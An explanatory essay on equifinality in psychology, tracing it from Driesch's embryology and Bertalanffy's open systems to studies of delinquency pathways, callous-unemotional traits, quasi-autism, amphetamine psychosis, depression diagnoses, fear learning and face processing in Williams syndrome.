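# Equifinality in psychology: why similar behaviours can arise from different underlying mechanisms

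## What equifinality means and where the idea came from

Equifinality is the principle that a system can reach the same outcome from different starting conditions or through different processes. In psychology, for example, a girl and a boy may both never speak in class, but for different reasons. The girl knows most of the answers but keeps quiet because she expects her classmates to laugh, as children did at her last school. The boy has a mild hearing loss after years of ear infections and often misses the question. A teacher who records only how often each child speaks will record zero for both. Reassurance may help the girl, but it will do little for the boy, who needs a seat near the front or a hearing aid.

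Multifinality is the opposite pattern, in which the same starting condition or cause leads to different outcomes. For example, some children whose classmates mock them fall silent, while others start fights. Everyday speech blurs the difference between a developmental pathway and a mechanism. A developmental pathway is the sequence of causes and events through which a person came to have a trait, disorder or habit. A mechanism is the set of organised parts and operations that produces a behaviour now. If a girl was mocked in a playground two years ago and now keeps her hand down in class because she expects ridicule, the mocking is part of her pathway and the expectation is the mechanism.

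The idea came from embryology, where one of its discoverers took it as proof that physics and chemistry could not explain life.

### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that an embryo is a mosaic in which each cell's fate is already set. Hans Driesch agreed, and in 1891 he set out to confirm the result in sea urchin embryos, whose first two cells he could shake apart without killing either. Kearl describes the procedure in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*. Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a small glass container with a little sea water and shook it hard for about five minutes. Only about ten cells came apart in each batch, so he repeated the work until he had about fifty. Thirty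 survived the first divisions, each dividing like half of a normal embryo, much as Roux would have predicted. The next day Driesch found small but complete larvae.

The starting point and early development both differed from normal, but the result was still a sea urchin larva. In 1910 Jesse McClendon got whole embryos from separated frog cells, which suggests that Roux's needle, rather than anything peculiar to frogs, caused his half embryos. Driesch also compressed sea urchin embryos, which pushed nuclei into regions they would not normally have entered. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* reports that he obtained normal larvae from these too. Not every starting point leads to a larva, however. When experimenters cut an unfertilised sea urchin egg across its equator and fertilised both halves, the lower half gave a nearly normal embryo and the upper half a hollow ball of cells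 with no gut, according to *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm*.

Before he turned against mechanical explanation, Driesch described development as a chain of chemical triggers in a theoretical work of 1894. Churchill's *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* follows this work in detail. In this theory, every nucleus kept the full hereditary endowment, but the surrounding cytoplasm let only certain stimuli through, so a cell's position in the whole decided what it became. An experiment in the winter of 1894–95 undid the theory. Driesch cut embryos near the equator at the gastrula stage, when a primitive gut has formed. Both halves closed over the wound and grew into small, healthy larvae, whose guts had the usual three sections in the usual proportions.

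For an intact embryo, Driesch could suppose that stimuli spreading from the two ends marked the places where the gut narrows. In a half embryo, the stimuli would have to weaken by just the right amount and the receptive zones would have to move, wherever the experimenter cut. A machine can switch between built-in courses, he reasoned, but no machine could have a course for each of the infinitely many possible cuts. He published the argument in 1899 as a proof of vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life. Driesch (1908) restated it in *The science and philosophy of the organism*, his Gifford Lectures in Aberdeen.

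Driesch's argument has a gap: he had shown that his own machine, with its triggers and filters, could not do the job, but he inferred that no machine could. Churchill observes that Driesch might have revised the mechanics or designed experiments on the nucleus, but instead gave purpose a larger role. Biologists now attribute the flexibility of such embryos to signals between cells, as *Molecular asymmetry in the cephalochordate embryo revealed by single-blastomere transcriptome profiling* explains, though *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* still describes the molecular mechanisms as poorly understood.

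### Bertalanffy's open systems

Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a biologist who began his career in Vienna, thought that Driesch had asked the right question but given a poor answer. Drack (2015), in *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution*, places him between the mechanists and the vitalists of his day, since he credited Driesch with bringing the concept of wholeness into science but rejected the soul-like agent introduced with it. His own answer relied on the difference between closed systems, which are isolated from their surroundings, and open systems, such as living things, which take in and give off matter. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, argued that any open system that settles into a steady state must show equifinality, so the supposed violation of physical law disappears.

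His simplest example is a vessel in which a substance flows in at a constant rate and a reaction uses it up in proportion to the amount present. In symbols, dx/dt = a − kx, where x is the amount in the vessel, a the inflow and k the rate constant of the reaction. Let a be 10 units a minute and k be 0.5 per minute. When x stands below 20, less disappears than arrives and the amount rises. When x stands above 20, more disappears than arrives and the amount falls. At exactly 20 the two flows balance, since 0.5 × 20 = 10. The full solution is

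x(t) = a/k + (x₀ − a/k)e^(−kt),

where x₀ is the starting amount. The starting amount appears only in the second term, and that term shrinks towards zero. A vessel that starts empty holds about 12.6 units after two minutes, and a vessel that starts with 100 holds about 49.4. After ten minutes they hold about 19.9 and 20.5.

The rate at which the amount in each vessel changes depends on conditions at that moment, and nothing in either vessel aims at 20. The equation for this can be rearranged so that the present amount seems to depend on the final one, but it still describes the same ordinary causes. Bertalanffy pointed out that such formulas had made biologists uneasy and encouraged vitalists.

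In a closed reaction, by contrast, the end state depends on the total amount of material at the start. Suppose that substance A turns into substance B, that B turns back into A at an equal rate, and that nothing enters or leaves. A vessel that starts with 100 units of A ends with 50 of A and 50 of B, while one that starts with 40 units of A ends with 20 of each. The difference persists because the total in each vessel never changes. Bertalanffy generalised this into the theorem that a closed system cannot be equifinal with regard to all its elements. The theorem still allows a closed system to reach the same end state from some different starting points. A vessel with 100 units of A and a vessel with 30 of A and 70 of B both end with 50 of each, because their totals are the same.

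Open systems are not always equifinal. An open system may grow without limit or keep oscillating, and Bertalanffy admitted that he could prove only in special cases that a steady state exists. Some open systems have two stable states, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches.

He had evidence from growth. In one experiment he reproduced, a vitamin deficiency stopped young rats from growing at day 50. Once they were back on a normal diet, their growth curve was later and steeper, but they still reached the normal adult weight. His growth equation subtracts the rate at which tissue breaks down from the rate at which it is built up, and the final weight it predicts depends on those two rates, not on the starting weight.

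Bertalanffy's mathematics refutes Driesch's claim that physics forbids what the embryos did, but it does not explain how they did it. In a slightly larger model, with three substances, he showed that the ratio between them at the steady state depends on the reaction constants, not the amount of inflow. This resembles the way a small larva's gut keeps its proportions. But Drack reports that Bertalanffy himself thought nobody could derive three-dimensional form from concentrations alone. Bertalanffy described equifinality as an "explanation in principle".

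### Organisms and machines

Bertalanffy used the same reasoning to distinguish organisms from machines. He wrote that processes in machine-like structures follow a fixed pathway, so changing the starting conditions or the course of the process changes the result, whereas organisms reach the same end despite such changes. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed this claim in an unpublished dictionary of cybernetics, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Klaus Krippendorff's Dictionary of Cybernetics* dates to February 1986. In the entry, available as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, he attributed to Bertalanffy the view that equifinality can distinguish organisms from physical devices, and said that computer modelling of such behaviour had blurred the distinction.

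Equifinality is a property of systems that settle into a stable state, living or not, so observing it in a system is not evidence that the system is alive. The vessel in Bertalanffy's own example is not alive, and he noted that industrial chemists were increasingly using continuous-flow reactors of this kind. He also made an exception, in a footnote, for machines with feedback. A thermostat brings a cold room and a hot room to the same temperature. A short computer program that repeatedly adds a small multiple of a − kx to x will bring any starting number to 20 when a/k is 20.

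### The term enters psychology

Developmental psychopathology is the study of how individual patterns of maladaptive behaviour begin and unfold. *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental psychopathology* (Cicchetti & Rogosch, 1996), an editorial for a special issue of the field's journal, established both terms in the field. Researchers had already been using them, mostly to explain results after the fact. Cicchetti and Rogosch asked their contributors to use the ideas in the research itself, and they urged a shift from average effects across groups to the routes that individuals take. They took equifinality, including the example of embryos, from Bertalanffy. They applied it to their own subject, arguing that a variety of developmental pathways may lead to a given outcome and that researchers should not expect a single main one. For multifinality, they cited the systems theorist Anthony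 Wilden. Under this principle, an adverse event need not have the same result in every person, because its effect depends on the rest of the system in which it occurs.

Cicchetti and Rogosch wrote that there are limits on how much diversity is possible and that some outcomes are more likely than others, so prediction can still be useful.

Psychology took the general pattern of equifinality from biology without the mathematics behind it. The editorial contains no equations and does not show that any disorder is a steady state. This would have mattered to Bertalanffy, who distinguished analogies, which are superficial similarities he considered worthless to science, from homologies, in which different causes obey formally identical laws. The claim that many pathways lead to depression neither depends on his mathematics nor gains support from it, so the evidence has to come from studies of people.

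The kind of outcome also changed. In the vessel it was a number, but in the clinic it is often a diagnosis, which may cover quite different conduct. Whether two cases have the same outcome then depends on how finely one describes them. This is true even of the two vessels, whose contents at ten minutes agree to the nearest ten units but differ at the first decimal place. A broad label such as "conduct problems" will produce more equifinality than a narrow one, simply because it covers more kinds of conduct.

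Psychologists also use "equifinality" in another sense, for the many means by which one person can reach one goal. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, emphasised that people vary their actions to keep some perceived state constant. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind keeps the car in its lane by turning the wheel differently from moment to moment. In their theory of goal systems, Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues call means equifinal when they all serve the same goal, as running, swimming and cycling all serve the goal of getting fit. They also use "multifinality" differently, for a single means that serves several goals at once.

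In the many-means sense, someone or something has a goal, and the route varies because the goal stays fixed. People who develop depression through different pathways, by contrast, are not aiming at it or choosing among means. Bertalanffy had listed regulation by feedback and action guided by foresight of a goal as kinds of directedness separate from equifinality, and he thought that confusion between them had muddled theoretical biology. The many-means sense still matters for studying behaviour, because if one person can reach the same result in several ways, then even that person's repeated performance may come from more than one process.

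### History and mechanism

The definition of equifinality covers similar outcomes that arise from different starting conditions or through different processes, and either difference can occur without the other. People with different histories may therefore share the same present mechanism. The table shows the four combinations of same or different history and same or different mechanism, using pairs of children who are all equally silent in class.

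| | Same mechanism now | Different mechanisms now |
|---|---|---|
| **Same history** | Classmates mocked both twins at the same school. Both now expect ridicule. | Two brothers moved to a country whose language they did not know. One still cannot follow the lesson; the other follows it and is ashamed of his accent. |
| **Different histories** | Classmates mocked one child and a harsh father mocked the other. Both now expect ridicule. | Classmates mocked one child, who expects ridicule. Ear infections damaged the other's hearing, and he misses the question. |

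Bertalanffy's two vessels belong at the lower left because they have the same inflow and rate constant, although one began empty and the other with 100 units. An example for the upper right is a pair of vessels that both start empty, one with the original inflow of 10 and rate constant of 0.5, the other with an inflow of 40 and a rate constant of 2. Both settle at 20, because the steady state depends only on the ratio of inflow to rate constant, a/k. Someone who sees only the final level can work out this ratio but not the inflow or the rate constant. Watching the vessels fill would distinguish them within a minute, because the one with the larger rate constant fills much faster.

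Driesch's larvae also fit best at the lower left. A larva from half an embryo is smaller than usual but, strikingly, it had the normal parts in the normal arrangement. In the founding case of equifinality, then, different histories led to what looks like the same organisation. This does not show that different mechanisms underlie the same behaviour, and anyone who cites the principle to support that claim needs other evidence.

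More generally, equifinality allows different mechanisms to produce the same behaviour, but it doesn't imply that they do. Two silent children may both be afraid, even if one has been bullied and the other has not. A psychologist who discovers that difference has found two pathways, but she still has to find out what keeps each child quiet now. Nor does a shared past guarantee a shared mechanism, as the example of the two brothers shows. The past stops mattering in the vessel, but it still matters in some other systems. Bertalanffy set aside systems whose behaviour depends on the course they took earlier, such as magnetic materials. People have memories, so part of their history is often still part of the mechanism, and a good account of the girl's silence will mention the playground.

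A distinction from the study of vision helps clarify what makes two mechanisms the same. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it follows and the form in which it represents the information. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out those steps.

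A child can add 28 and 35 by counting on from 28, another child can add the columns and carry the one, and a calculator can do the sum in binary. All three get 63, so they compute the same thing by different steps. If the second child did the same column addition on an abacus, the steps would stay the same but the material would change. Philosophers discuss such cases as multiple realisability. A claim that two systems "work the same way" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level, which could be what they compute, the steps they use or the material that carries out those steps. The two children have the same kind of brain tissue but use different algorithms, and a test that marks only the answer gives both full credit.

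## Different histories behind the same disorder or conduct

With a school programme, half the pupils might each have eight fewer outbursts a month while the other half do not change. The average reduction is four a month, although no pupil improved by that amount. A researcher who cares only about the average will treat the spread around it as error variance, meaning variation that her explanation does not account for. Cicchetti and Rogosch wanted researchers to examine that spread because some of it may reflect real differences in how individuals reached an outcome. They regarded studies of averages, which had taught the field a good deal about depression and conduct disorder, as a first generation of research on which studies of individual pathways could build.

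They wanted researchers to plan for several pathways from the start. Their main method was to sort people into subgroups whose members closely resemble one another, and then check whether the members also share the processes behind their difficulties. But anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find subgroups by chance, so a proposed division should predict something that the researchers did not use to make it.

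### Two routes to teenage delinquency

Most young people who break the law do not become antisocial adults, although almost all antisocial adults were antisocial children. Moffitt (1993), in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, argued that similar delinquent behaviour has different causes in two groups. In the small life-course-persistent group, antisocial behaviour starts in early childhood, when a child with subtle cognitive problems or a difficult temperament grows up in a harsh or disrupted home. The child's difficulties and the problems at home make each other worse, and the behaviour lasts into midlife. The larger adolescence-limited group consists of ordinary teenagers who are physically mature years before they gain adult rights. They copy delinquent peers to show their independence, and most stop once they have adult roles.

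Moffitt and Caspi (2001), in *Childhood predictors differentiate life-course persistent and adolescence-limited antisocial pathways*, tested this with the Dunedin Study, which has followed 1,037 children born in one New Zealand city in 1972–73. They counted a child as antisocial if parents and teachers both reported extreme problems and the problems appeared on at least three of four occasions between ages 5 and 11. Teenagers counted as antisocial if they reported extreme delinquency at 15 or 18. Those who met both criteria formed the persistent group (47 boys and 6 girls), and those who met only the second formed the adolescence-limited group (122 boys and 78 girls).

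Moffitt and Caspi then compared the groups on 26 childhood measures, covering the family, the child's cognitive and neurological health, and temperament and behaviour. The persistent group had a history of inadequate parenting, cognitive difficulties and poorly controlled behaviour, while the adolescence-limited group did not. The finding about behaviour is partly circular, since early behaviour problems helped to define the persistent group, so the results for parenting and cognition are stronger evidence. There were too few persistent girls for a statistical test, although their average scores followed the same pattern as the boys'.

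Moffitt (2018) reports in *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond* that by mid-adolescence the two groups of boys no longer differed in the amount of antisocial behaviour, whether measured by their own reports, their parents' reports or police records. The kind of behaviour did differ somewhat, because the persistent boys reported more violence and courts convicted them of it more often. Whether the two groups behaved alike at 15 therefore depends on whether we compare the amount or the kind of behaviour. The groups diverged further in adulthood. Between the ages of 26 and 38, courts convicted 55% of the persistent men and 30% of the adolescence-limited men, compared with 18% of all men in the cohort.

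Some researchers have asked whether the adolescence-limited group simply has less of the same risks as the persistent group, which would mean that both followed one pathway. Average scores don't rule this out. *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure* (Carlisi, Moffitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among the Dunedin participants scanned, mean childhood IQ was 93 in the persistent group, 101 in the adolescence-limited group and 104 in those with little antisocial behaviour. Moffitt answers that the adolescence-limited group is close to average on childhood risks and that the well-behaved group is unusually fortunate. That may be so, but the middle group would also be near average if the groups differed only in their amount of risk.

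A cause that matters for only one group is better evidence of two pathways. Moffitt describes a survey of 6,500 American adolescents in which a wide gap between physical maturity and autonomy predicted drug use and minor offences, but not the violent offences typical of the persistent group.

These studies mostly examine histories, and there is less evidence on present mechanisms. At 18 the persistent boys were impulsive, hostile and callous, while the adolescence-limited boys had unconventional values and a stronger wish for close relationships. This suggests that the two groups broke the law for different reasons. Carlisi and colleagues scanned the brains of 672 people at age 45 and found a smaller cortical surface in the persistent group than in either of the others. The cortex was slightly thinner in both antisocial groups than in the rest, with no difference between the two. These results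 are harder to interpret because the scans came thirty years after the teenage offences, so they may show the effects of a hard life as well as its causes. It is also not known how a smaller cortical surface would lead to offending.

Lawyers on both sides of US Supreme Court cases about sentencing juveniles to death or to life without parole have used Moffitt's work on this distinction. One side argued that persistent offenders were unlikely to reform, while the other argued that such offenders had cognitive deficits and that lawbreaking is normal for adolescents. But a court that sees a 15-year-old for the first time often has no record of his behaviour at 5, and Moffitt says that no single assessment yet has enough evidence behind it to replace that record.

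### Callous-unemotional traits and parent training

Such an assessment could measure callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), a study led by the psychologist Essi Viding, used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. Viding's team divided the most antisocial tenth of the children into those with and without high callous-unemotional traits.

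To estimate genetic influence on an extreme group, researchers look at the average score of the extreme children's twins. Put the population average at 0 and the extreme children's average at 1. Suppose that their identical twins average 0.8 and their fraternal twins 0.4. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Doubling the difference therefore gives an estimate of how much of the gap between the extreme group and the population is due to genes:

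2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8, or 80%.

If the averages were instead 0.65 and 0.5, the estimate would be only 30%. The fraternal twins would also resemble each other more than their genes could explain, which would suggest some influence from their shared home. The calculation assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the behaviour.

Viding's team estimated the heritability of antisocial behaviour at 81% in children with callous-unemotional traits and 30% in children without them. *Born this way?*, a review of the causes of psychopathy, reports that the shared environment had no detectable influence in the callous-unemotional group. Other studies of young children have given less uniform results. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, for example, found that the shared environment was important.

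Heritability is evidence about why groups of children differ, so it concerns their histories. Evidence on how children respond to distress is more useful for understanding what happens in a child when he hits someone. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, report that children with callous-unemotional traits show less empathy and guilt, and that their brains respond less to signs of distress in others. This is some evidence that the present mechanism differs as well as the history. For example, one boy may keep hitting because his classmate's tears hardly affect him, while another, who would be upset by the tears, hits because he mistook a bump in the corridor for an attack.

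The same treatment may not work equally well when the mechanisms differ. Parent training teaches parents to reward good behaviour and to respond to bad behaviour with calm, consistent discipline, such as a short time-out. In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on such a programme for parents of young boys with conduct problems. Boys with callous-unemotional traits did as well as the others while parents were learning to use rewards, but they responded less to time-out and showed less emotion during it. One would expect this if these boys care less about punishment or disapproval.

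Parent training can still help children with callous-unemotional traits, even though different mechanisms underlie their disruptive behaviour. In 2023 Samantha Perlstein and colleagues combined the results of sixty studies of treatments for disruptive behaviour, including parent training. Children with these traits improved about as much as other children, but their problems were more severe both before and after treatment. The evidence supports offering them parent training, with more emphasis on rewards and probably more help afterwards.

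### Autism-like behaviour after institutional care

Autism usually has strong genetic roots, and researchers have found little evidence that a child's experiences after birth cause it. After Romania's communist government fell, British families adopted Romanian children who had spent their early lives severely deprived in orphanages. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter and his colleagues followed 165 of them, along with 52 children adopted within the UK. Some of the Romanian children showed marked autistic features, a pattern Rutter called "quasi-autism". Every child with it had spent more than six months in an institution. A Dutch study found a similar pattern in 13 of 80 Romanian adoptees, according to *Controversies in autism*.

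Reviewers disagree about how closely the pattern first resembled ordinary autism. Rutter's team saw differences at age 4 when it compared the adoptees with a small group of other autistic children. The adoptees communicated more flexibly, approached people unusually readily and had more odd preoccupations, with things such as watches and light switches, and more of them were girls. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, however, describes the two patterns as indistinguishable at 4, with differences emerging by 6. About a quarter of the affected adoptees had lost the autistic features by 11.

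For most of the others, the features lasted. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) followed 26 of the affected adoptees into their twenties and found that autistic difficulties persisted after about two decades in adoptive families. The study also illustrates multifinality, because another 75 adoptees had spent about as long in the institutions without developing quasi-autism. Deprivation alone therefore does not explain who was affected.

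*What Is Distinctive About Autism Arising Following Severe Institutional Deprivation?* (Rodriguez-Perez, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) compared the 26 adoptees with autistic children from London, 21 aged 11 and 24 aged 15. Parents answered 32 questions about symptoms. At 11, the London children averaged 16.5 symptoms, the 26 adoptees 8.8 and the UK adoptees 3.1. At 15, the two autistic groups no longer differed significantly on any of the three symptom scales. The samples were small, and the London 15-year-olds were not the same children as the 11-year-olds, so it is unclear whether the groups grew more alike.

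Answers to single questions are more revealing. At 15, the adoptees were nearly twice as likely as the London group to ask socially inappropriate questions. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues suggest that this may come from disinhibited social engagement, a tendency to be overfamiliar with people, which is common among children from such institutions. A boy might ask a stranger how much she earns because he treats everyone as a friend or because he has not grasped the social rule, but the answer on the form would be the same.

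The symptoms in the deprived adoptees clustered into the same three areas that an older diagnostic manual used for autism, and Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues take this to suggest that the two conditions are equivalent. The inference is weak because the clustering shows only which answers tend to occur together, and different causes can produce the same clusters. The model also missed one of the five standards of fit set by the study. The two groups' histories differ, but nobody yet knows how deprivation produces the pattern or whether the same processes sustain it in both groups. For now, a treatment developed for ordinary autism needs to be tested separately in children like these.

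### Amphetamine psychosis

Amphetamine psychosis and paranoid schizophrenia have different causes but may share part of their mechanism. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts how, in 1958, the psychiatrist Philip Connell described 42 patients who had become psychotic on amphetamine and whose condition he could not distinguish from paranoid schizophrenia. He insisted that the drug itself was responsible. Experimenters later gave volunteers high doses and produced the psychosis within hours to days, and it cleared within days of the last dose.

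The neuroscientist Solomon Snyder argued that amphetamine psychosis could serve as a model of schizophrenia. The two conditions have similar symptoms, and the drugs that relieve schizophrenia also relieve amphetamine psychosis. He took this shared response to the drugs as a sign of a shared mechanism. Amphetamine makes nerve cells release more of the chemical messenger dopamine, and the antipsychotic drugs of the time blocked dopamine's receptors, so overactive dopamine signalling was an obvious candidate for that mechanism.

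Two disorders that respond to the same drug need not have the same underlying mechanism. Paracetamol lowers fever in both influenza and malaria because both illnesses raise body temperature through the same late step. An antipsychotic may likewise act on a late step shared by psychosis that amphetamine set off and psychosis with another cause. While amphetamine remains in the patient's body, it is part of the present mechanism as well as the history, so the two mechanisms probably overlap without being identical.

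Diagnostic manuals distinguish amphetamine-induced psychosis from a primary psychotic disorder partly by whether the psychosis outlasts intoxication and withdrawal. The same medication may calm patients with either condition in an emergency ward. The cause matters more over the following months, because a patient with amphetamine-induced psychosis may stay well by avoiding amphetamine, while one with a primary disorder may need treatment for years.

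### One label, different symptoms

In the cases so far, researchers compared people who behaved alike in at least some respects, but people who share a diagnosis may not. The American manual's definition of major depression lists nine symptoms and requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither of these two, which leaves 227 that qualify.

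A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed items, so any two people with the diagnosis must share at least one. But they may have no symptom in common, because some items cover opposites. For example, one woman has low mood, poor appetite, insomnia, fatigue and a sense of worthlessness. Another has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a night, moves slowly, can't concentrate and thinks about suicide. The only item they share is disturbed sleep, which covers both sleeping too little and sleeping too much.

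Diagnostic heterogeneity, in which people share a diagnosis but differ in their symptoms, is easy to mistake for equifinality. If two women had the same diagnosis but almost entirely different symptoms, and one became ill after a bereavement and the other after a thyroid disorder, this would not be equifinality, because their outcomes were not the same. To show equifinality, a researcher would have to find people with closely matching symptoms and then show that their histories or mechanisms differ.

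Cicchetti and Rogosch expected both kinds of variation, and they warned against considering a diagnosis apart from the rest of the person. They wrote that depression in a child has different implications for later development if the child also has conduct disorder, and that alcoholism varies a good deal with a person's history of antisocial behaviour. In such cases, some apparent pathways to one disorder may actually lead to different disorders that share a name.

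### Whether "many pathways" can be wrong

Equifinality and multifinality together can accommodate any result. Suppose a study asks whether childhood neglect leads to depression. Neglected people who become depressed fit the hypothesis. Equifinality covers depressed people who were never neglected, since they must have taken another pathway. Multifinality covers neglected people who never become depressed. People with neither neglect nor depression need no explanation. Every possible participant belongs to one of these four groups, so no result could count against the two principles. This is easy to miss in hindsight because, as Freud observed in 1920, a life traced back from its outcome looks inevitable, although nobody could have predicted the outcome from the beginning.

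A claim of equifinality is easier to test when it concerns a particular disorder. Nineteenth-century doctors attributed general paresis, a fatal condition with delusions and dementia, to causes including drink, heredity and overwork. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of paresis, and doctors now recognise syphilis as the cause. A claim that the disease itself had many independent causes would have been wrong.

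Cicchetti and Rogosch's point about limits on diversity is a reasonable reply, but they did not specify the limits, so it rules nothing out. Specific theories have to supply them. Moffitt's did in 1993, when she predicted that fewer than 10% of males would belong to the persistent group and that the adolescence-limited group would have ordinary childhoods and recover in early adulthood. More than a hundred longitudinal studies have since found groups that roughly match hers. However, their methods can divide even a continuous range of life histories into a few groups, so the number of groups is weaker support for her theory than the differences in causes and outcomes between them.

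Some of her predictions were less accurate. The adolescence-limited men took longer to recover than she had expected, and many still had problems in their thirties, especially with alcohol. Her theory already allowed for "snares", such as addiction or a criminal record, that delay a person's exit from crime. Snares could be used to excuse almost any failed prediction, but the theory also predicts that late starters who go on offending will have met more of them. An Australian study of more than 3,000 people confirmed this. Moffitt has also suggested that adolescence now lasts longer than it did when she wrote, but she offered this explanation after the results, and the evidence for it is still disputed.

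Nearly three decades after the editorial, the psychologist Seth Pollak was still asking researchers to follow its advice. In *Continuing the momentum of developmental psychopathology*, Pollak (2024) wrote that they should use equifinality and multifinality to design studies, not only to explain their results, and that if several pathways are possible, they should say which one a study is meant to capture. He thought research on mental disorder had stalled partly because most studies compare a troubled group with an untroubled one. Troubled people do worse on almost any task, so a poor score reveals little about what is specific to their condition. Studies of childhood adversity have the same weakness, since they link it to outcomes as different as heart disease, low self-esteem and every mental disorder.

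Pollak also criticised selecting participants with a single standard instrument, such as the one that most autism researchers use. This practice is meant to make the group more uniform, but he argued that it also narrows the range of pathways researchers can see. Asking only whether an event happened has a similar effect. Three people may all report that they gave a talk, though one was terrified, one delighted and one bored.

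Other researchers doubt that separate pathways will help much with prediction. Most links between early experiences and later outcomes are modest at best. Caspi, Moffitt and others have proposed a general factor, "p", that represents a person's overall liability to mental disorder, as "g" represents general intelligence. Scores on this factor account for more of the variation in later outcomes than specific risks do. A clinic trying to predict which children will need help in ten years may therefore do better with a measure of general liability than with a list of pathways. But the clinic can't tell from a child's general score whether time-out is likely to work.

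## The same response from different processes in people and animals

To test whether different mechanisms produce the same behaviour in two people or animals, a researcher has to find a situation in which those mechanisms would lead to different behaviour.

### Fear learned in three ways

People can come to fear something because it hurt them, because they saw it hurt someone else or because somebody warned them about it. In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared these three ways of learning. One group of volunteers received electric shocks after seeing a certain face, another watched a film of someone else receiving them, and a third was only told that a shock would follow the face. The researchers measured fear by skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups responded to it about equally.

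Olsson and Phelps then showed the face very briefly and immediately replaced it with another picture. This technique, called masking, is meant to keep people from consciously seeing the face. The volunteers who had felt or watched the shocks still responded to the masked face, but those who had only heard the warning did not.

One explanation is that learned fear can come from two processes. Receiving shocks trains a fast, automatic process that depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, while a warning creates a conscious expectation of harm. Either can produce fear when the face is visible, but a conscious expectation can't produce fear of a face the person doesn't know is there. The rival explanation is that all learned fear comes from conscious expectation, however a person acquired it.

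Mertens, Boddez and colleagues, in *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning* (2018), favour the single-process explanation. If warnings and shocks worked through different processes, changes to an experiment should affect the two kinds of fear differently. But they found many similarities. For example, both kinds of fear were stronger for pictures of snakes and spiders than for pictures of harmless animals or flowers, and both spread to similar pictures. They found a difference only for masking, and the evidence for it came from Olsson and Phelps's experiment. They caution that most of the similarities come from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

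Another way to test whether fear is an expectation is to tell people that the shocks are over. If it is, fear should disappear as soon as they believe the announcement, and in most studies it does. In a 2012 experiment, however, the skin response fell immediately, but people still startled more at the picture that had come with shocks. Other researchers have since found that an announcement can abolish this startle response too.

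Brain studies give the two-process account more support. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016) compared people who were told which picture predicted a shock, and when this changed, with people who had to learn it from the shocks. In the informed group, activity in the two regions named in the title changed with the instructions. Activity in the amygdala followed the shocks in both groups, regardless of the instructions. Phelps had also studied a patient, SP, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides. SP's skin responded normally to a shock but never to the blue square that predicted it, although she could explain that the square meant a shock was coming. This doesn't settle the matter, because the amygdala might be needed to turn an expectation into a bodily response rather than for a separate kind of learning.

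The masking is also open to doubt. Mertens and Engelhard (2020) point out in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* that a picture shown for 33 milliseconds may be invisible to one person and plain to another. They examined 41 studies and found no convincing evidence that people can learn a fear without noticing what predicts the shock, but *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (2014) reports skin responses to masked pictures that many participants could not identify. The review does not contradict Olsson and Phelps's result, because their volunteers learned about a face they could see and were shown the masked one only afterwards.

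Poor masking alone would not explain why only the warned group failed to respond, because that group would have seen the face too. However, fear based on a warning may be more fragile and fail when the face is hard to see. The masking result is good evidence that the three groups' fears differed in some way, but weaker evidence that two separate processes produced them.

### Faces in Williams syndrome

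Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition in which a small stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People with it have an average IQ of about 55 and great difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks. Yet adolescents and adults with the syndrome often score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition. Some theorists concluded that humans have an innate module for faces, which develops normally in Williams syndrome even though much else does not.

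The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a normal test score need not come from normal processing. One such test is the Benton test, in which a person sees a photograph of a face and picks out the same face from a set of six. Someone could do this by comparing eyebrows. In 2003 the psychologists Duchaine and Weidenfeld covered everything in the photographs except the eyebrows and hairline, and many ordinary volunteers still scored in the normal range.

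Most adults are sensitive to the spacing between facial features as well as to the features themselves, and find faces much harder to recognise upside down. Karmiloff-Smith thought that people with Williams syndrome relied more on single features. In *Exploring the Williams syndrome face-processing debate* (2004), Karmiloff-Smith, Thomas and colleagues compared them with typical people across a wide range of ages instead of with one matched group. They found that the effect of turning a face upside down increased with age in typical people, but did not find this increase in people with Williams syndrome.

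A year earlier, however, Helen Tager-Flusberg and her colleagues had found evidence that people with Williams syndrome perceive a face as a whole, as typical adults do. They showed people a face and then asked them, for example, which of two noses belonged to it. Typical adults do better when they see the noses in the whole face than when they see them alone, and they lose this advantage when the faces are upside down. People with Williams syndrome showed the same pattern.

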